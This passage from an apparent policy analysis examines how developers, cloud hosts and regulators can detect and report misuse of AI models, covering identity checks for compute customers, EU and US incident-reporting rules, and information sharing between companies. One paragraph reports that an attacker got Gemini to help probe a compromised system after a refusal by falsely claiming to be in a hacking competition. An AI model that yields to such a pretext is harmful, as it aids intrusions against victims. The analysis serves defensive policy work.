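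With confidential computing, which OpenAI is testing for its own service, the cloud provider can't read the prompts, the answers or the running model, even through the hypervisor. It still knows the billing details, chip hours, power use, and the volume and destination of the traffic, and it can still turn the machine off.

| Arrangement | Who knows the user | Who can read the prompts | What else others can observe | Who can stop it |
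|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on a company's API | The company, for its direct customer | The company's systems, at least while answering | Little beyond encrypted traffic to the company | The company |
| Rented machine | Compute provider, for its direct customer | The renter; the provider only by inspecting the machine | Chip hours, power use and network traffic | Compute provider |
| Rented machine with confidential computing | Compute provider, for its direct customer | The renter | Chip hours, power use and network traffic | Compute provider |
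| User's own machine | Nobody but the user | The user | Internet traffic, if the user connects it | The user |

In principle, the provider could use attestation to require proof that a renter's protected program included an approved misuse classifier, without reading any prompts. But somebody would have to approve each version of the program, and a renter who didn't want a classifier could choose another provider or buy a machine.

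A compute provider can therefore stop much more misuse than it can detect. It usually has to wait for someone else, such as a victim or the police, to report which customer to investigate. Checking customers' identities would make it easier to find the person responsible afterwards, but the provider still wouldn't know what that person was asking the model.

A company that sells an open-weight model through an API is in a much better position to monitor misuse, if it chooses to. Some of these companies promise not to keep the text. FriendliAI's *Zero data retention*, updated in October 2026, says the company doesn't save prompts or answers by default after processing them. It could still check each request as it arrives, as OpenAI does for its own customers with zero retention. But if a host neither checks nor stores anything, its customers have about as much privacy as they would on their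 own machines.

### Whether monitoring moves misuse to open models

Better monitoring of closed models might send the people it catches to open ones. O'Brien and colleagues raised a version of this worry in 2023, arguing that restricting a closed model does less to prevent catastrophe in the long run if open models quickly reach the ability that led the developer to restrict it.

How serious this is depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. The best open models are still less capable than the best closed ones, and they can't run on an ordinary computer. On the exposed Ollama servers, the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72 per cent of the formats were compressed to 4 bits. Someone who leaves Claude or ChatGPT for a model of that size loses a good deal of capability. The largest open models need several data-centre chips, which most people would have to rent,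 so they would again depend on a compute provider.

Many harmful tasks don't need the best model. LameHug needed one that could write a few Windows commands, which an open model could do in 2025. The seller of the Mixtral-based chatbot also found an open model good enough for phishing emails and a password-stealing script.

The clearest example of switching models in 2026 involved defenders. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company asked frontier models to help analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked work involving malware. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company then turned to GLM, a family of models from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which publishes the weights of many of them. A criminal could switch for the same reason. However, Hugging Face switched because of refusals, and a developer can monitor its model more closely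 without making it refuse more often. Users may not notice the closer monitoring.

Attackers often stay with closed models even after one has refused them. Google found that state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran and China continued to misuse Gemini in 2025, although the company had been closing their accounts. When Gemini declined to help a suspected Chinese attacker find weaknesses in a compromised system, the attacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, and Gemini helped. An Iranian group pretended to be students and pasted in a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the group's wider campaign. If the group had run a model on its own machine, Google would not have received the script.

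According to Security Affairs, SentinelLABS also found that most attackers who use AI rely on commercial services. The resale market for stolen accounts suggests the same preference, since Jet Night's customers pay for access to leading models when they could download an open model for free. Some may only want to avoid setting one up, but they could pay a legitimate host to run an open model for them, so they probably think the closed models are better.

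This evidence, however, is seriously biased toward misuse of commercial services. Google can see misuse of Gemini, and Anthropic misuse of Claude, because each company runs its own model. Neither can see what someone who gave up on both now does on a private machine. SentinelLABS's search for API keys is likewise more likely to find malware that uses a commercial service. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers increasingly used AI in the last quarter of 2025, but an overall increase doesn't show whether the share using open models grew.

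A better test would be to track misuse after a developer tightens its monitoring, as Anthropic did with its retention rule in June 2026. If misuse of the covered models fell while police and security companies found more open models on seized computers and in malware, that would be good evidence that misuse had shifted to open models. A fall in detected misuse alone could mean that people had moved to open models, given up, or become better at hiding.

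On present evidence, monitoring probably moves some misuse to open-weight models, mostly by people who need only modest help or who plan carefully enough to set up their own machine. It probably moves less of the misuse that depends on the most capable models, such as long hacking campaigns run with little human help. Closer monitoring of those models is still worthwhile, because anyone it drives away has to accept a weaker model or find the hardware to run a larger one. That advantage shrinks each time a developer releases a more capable open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that policymakers explore whether they can require developers of high-risk models to keep control over access.

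## Duties to identify customers and report incidents

A cloud host can find out who its customers are, even if it cannot tell what they ask an open-weight model. Since 2023, researchers and the US government have proposed requiring hosts to identify some customers. European and US state laws instead require developers to tell the authorities when their models contribute to serious harm.

### Identity checks on large customers

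O'Brien and colleagues listed possible duties for compute providers in an appendix to their 2023 paper. Providers could verify the identity of new customers who rent, for example, more than 1,000 chips for three months. They could report how much computing each customer uses, and perhaps make customers register a model before running it at scale. Once someone had traced a harm to the right provider, law enforcement could use a "phone line" to alert that provider to the misuse. The provider could then help identify who had rented the machines and switch the model off, much as authorities can shut down the server behind an illegal drug market without knowing who runs it.

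*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out the identity checks in more detail, modelled on banking rules. A company that wanted more than a set amount of computing power would have to name its directors and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control it or own at least 25 per cent of it. It would also have to give their home addresses and government ID numbers and explain what the computing power was for. The provider would check these details against official registries, watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose, and report high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs would include unclear funding and strong ties to a country of concern.

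Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Providers could calculate each customer's total from the chip hours they already bill for, with warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less computing or far more.

A threshold this high would not affect the pathogen grower, who rented one or two chips for four hours and so used at most eight chip hours. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, or about 130 million chip hours. Even O'Brien and colleagues' example of 1,000 chips for three months comes to about 2 million chip hours.

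Any threshold low enough to include eight chip hours would also include every student who tests a chatbot. Egan and Heim's scheme covers training and leaves inference for later work, and they say smaller models that could help with weapons or hacking need other safeguards.

A separate threshold for inference might still help find large operations, such as someone running thousands of copies of a hacking agent, though not someone who asks a model only thirty questions. Heim and colleagues suggest that rules for models in use could depend on the scale of use, the model's access to the internet and how much it acts without supervision.

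Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers: keeping models secure, keeping records, verifying what customers tell regulators, and enforcing the rules. They consider keeping records and closing accounts highly feasible, since providers already do both. They also think providers could probably distinguish large-scale training from large-scale inference. But a provider can't currently check which model a customer is running, or block a specific model, without looking at the customer's code or data.

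Their definition of a compute provider also excludes services that offer ready-made models, such as Amazon Bedrock, although they say similar duties could apply to these services if regulators wanted them to. This is a large omission for misuse monitoring, because these services can check their customers' requests.

Customers may also split their work to stay below a threshold. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers made several smaller ones instead, a practice called structuring. An AI company could likewise divide a training run among several providers. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record both the total computing a customer uses and how fast the customer uses it, since a very high rate can reveal part of a larger project. Egan and Heim want providers to share information about such customers, and recommend government spot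 checks on companies that might be fronts.

Providers may also neglect their duties. Egan and Heim note that few banks complied with the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, when regulators didn't enforce them, and that reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Some cloud companies also have a conflict of interest because they hold a financial stake in the AI developers they serve, as Amazon does in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and recommend extra scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme.

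### The US proposal on foreign cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks that would apply to much smaller customers. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), covers "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented servers on which customers can run their own software. American providers would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers, keep records, and make their foreign resellers verify customers too. They would also have to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking.

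The Commerce Department was responding to hackers who briefly rent American servers and quickly replace them, sometimes through resellers that may not track who their customers are. Under the proposal, the Secretary could restrict or ban accounts for a foreign person who repeatedly used such servers for hacking, or for customers across an entire foreign jurisdiction.

The identity checks would have covered inference as well as training, because they didn't depend on what the customer did with the server. The reporting duty would have covered only training. If the pathogen grower lived abroad and rented an American machine, the provider would have had to verify their identity but not report anything. If they lived in the United States, the provider would have had to do neither.

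It's less clear whether a managed model service would have counted. According to *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the proposal covered services, including managed ones, on which a customer can run software that is "not predefined". A Bedrock customer who only sends questions to Claude doesn't choose what software runs on the server, so the service would probably have fallen outside this definition. On the same reading, the checks would not have applied to the Hugging Face accounts that the LameHug malware used.

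The department had already received 21 comments on an earlier version in 2021. Commenters generally supported identity checks, but most expected them to burden providers, which normally asked only for an email address and a payment method. Some argued that the checks would be ineffective because skilled hackers would get around them. Others feared that the threat of restrictions would drive foreign customers to non-American companies. The department responded by proposing to exempt providers with approved programmes to deter abuse.

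The stolen accounts at Microsoft and Amazon support the argument that customer identity checks are ineffective, but the checks would still make it harder for an ordinary criminal to open a new account after a ban.

The civil-liberties objection is harder to answer. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some evidence, and a dissident may have good reasons to rent a server anonymously. Governments could also demand the records for other purposes. Heim and colleagues point out that in 2022 the US government used foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to assist intelligence work when told to.

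Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For customers in allied countries, providers could report to the customer's own government instead. The scheme also covers only the few customers with very large workloads. This protects privacy much better than checking every foreign customer, but it leaves out nearly everyone who uses a model to commit a crime.

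The proposal has apparently not become law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the duty to report training. The identity checks come from a separate order, which he signed in January 2021, so the Commerce Department could in principle still adopt them.

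In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export regulation that might have restricted American cloud companies. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that, after the rescission, no US export control would appear to restrict selling computing power through the cloud.

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) brought back customer checks as a condition of chip export licences. For advanced chips going to China and Macau, the law firm Baker McKenzie reports, the recipient must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep prohibited users from getting remote access. Recipients that rent out computing power face additional conditions. These checks are meant to exclude military users and companies on US restriction lists,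 so a customer could pass them and still use a model to write malware.

### Incident reports under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the authorities. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers that don't sign the code must still track and report serious incidents.

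Under Commitment 9 of the Code, a developer must look for incidents beyond its own logs, in sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. It must also make it easier for users, and for companies that modify the model or build on it, to report incidents to the developer or the authorities. The deadline for its first report depends on the harm:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
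|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

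The GTG-1002 spying campaign would probably fall into the five-day category because some of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic spent ten days investigating the campaign's extent, so its first report might have been due halfway through that work. It could have reported what it knew and sent the rest later.

The reporting period could start much later when another company hosts the model. Suppose Amazon's reviewers discover that a Bedrock customer used Claude Fable 5 to disable a power station. Anthropic would have two days to report this after finding out, but Commitment 9 doesn't require Amazon to tell Anthropic. Amazon has signed the Code, but as a developer of its own models. The two companies could close this gap with a contract requiring Amazon to pass on confirmed incidents within, say, a day.

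Companies that run downstream applications may also fail to report incidents to the model's developer. The Code calls for developers to give these companies a way to report, but it doesn't bind the companies unless they become developers of covered models. Some will have their own reporting duty under another part of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants.

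A developer that publishes a model's weights must still report incidents if the model is in the most capable class. The Code suggests ways to monitor use without access to prompts, such as searching software repositories, known malware and public forums. SentinelLABS similarly searched uploaded malware for prompts and API keys. However, the open model that LameHug used was probably too small to be in the most capable class.

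By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Commitment 9. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek was on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still meet the Act's requirements for any covered model they offer in the EU, but they must show in another way that they do.

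US state laws add few reporting duties for hosts and downstream firms. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of very large models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Neither law requires a cloud company to report misuse of another developer's model. California accepts reports from the public, so a host or an application's operator could report an incident voluntarily. But the state's definition of a critical safety incident focuses on catastrophic harm, physical injury and models that escape control, so a campaign like GTG-1002 would probably not qualify.

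### Warnings between companies

If a company reports an attacker only to a regulator, the next company whose model the attacker tries gets no warning. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the agreement includes three large cloud companies and the developers whose models they host. Many smaller hosts and gateways, such as Hyperbolic and OpenRouter, are not part of it.

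A vulnerability might be a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. A company can describe it without naming the customer who used it, so it is much easier to share than an account record. There is little public evidence of how often members use the agreement or how quickly they respond. Anthropic says it gave other developers technical indicators from both GTG-1002 and the copying of Claude, but this does not show how much sharing goes through the Forum.

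Egan and Heim note that US antitrust law may restrict what competing compute providers can tell each other about their customers. But they cite a statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats would be unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They recommend that the government publish similar guidance for compute providers, or protect them by law.

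Companies can probably defend sharing a warning about an attack more easily than agreeing not to serve a particular customer. A joint ban could look like a boycott by competitors, and if one company flagged a researcher by mistake, that researcher might lose access to every leading model. It would be safer for each company to treat a warning as a reason to investigate, then make its own decision and hear its own appeals.

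Privacy law also limits what companies can share. In the EU, a network address or a hashed email address can count as personal data, which a company needs a legal basis to share. The US Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that provide communication or storage services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' messages, but lets them give other private companies records such as account details. How far the Act applies to prompts sent to AI models is unsettled.

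Egan and Heim suggest a technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. Suppose Anthropic and Amazon each have a list of payment cards from accounts they have suspended. In one version of the technique:

1. Each company encrypts its own list with a secret key and sends the result to the other.
2. Each company encrypts the list it receives again, with its own key.
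3. The companies compare the two results. The order of the keys makes no difference, so a card on both lists produces the same code, while the other codes remain unreadable.

This could let the four hosts in the earlier worked example recognise a shared customer. It wouldn't work if the attacker used a different card, address and email account with each host. If a card was stolen, a match might also lead both companies to its owner instead of the attacker.

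Several parties that have evidence of misuse don't develop or host models. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to circulate warnings about AI security threats among critical-infrastructure companies. Banks and several other industries already have such centres. A bank that found signs of an AI-assisted break-in on its network could alert other banks through such a centre. If the centre also passed the warning to developers, they could search their logs for the same attack.
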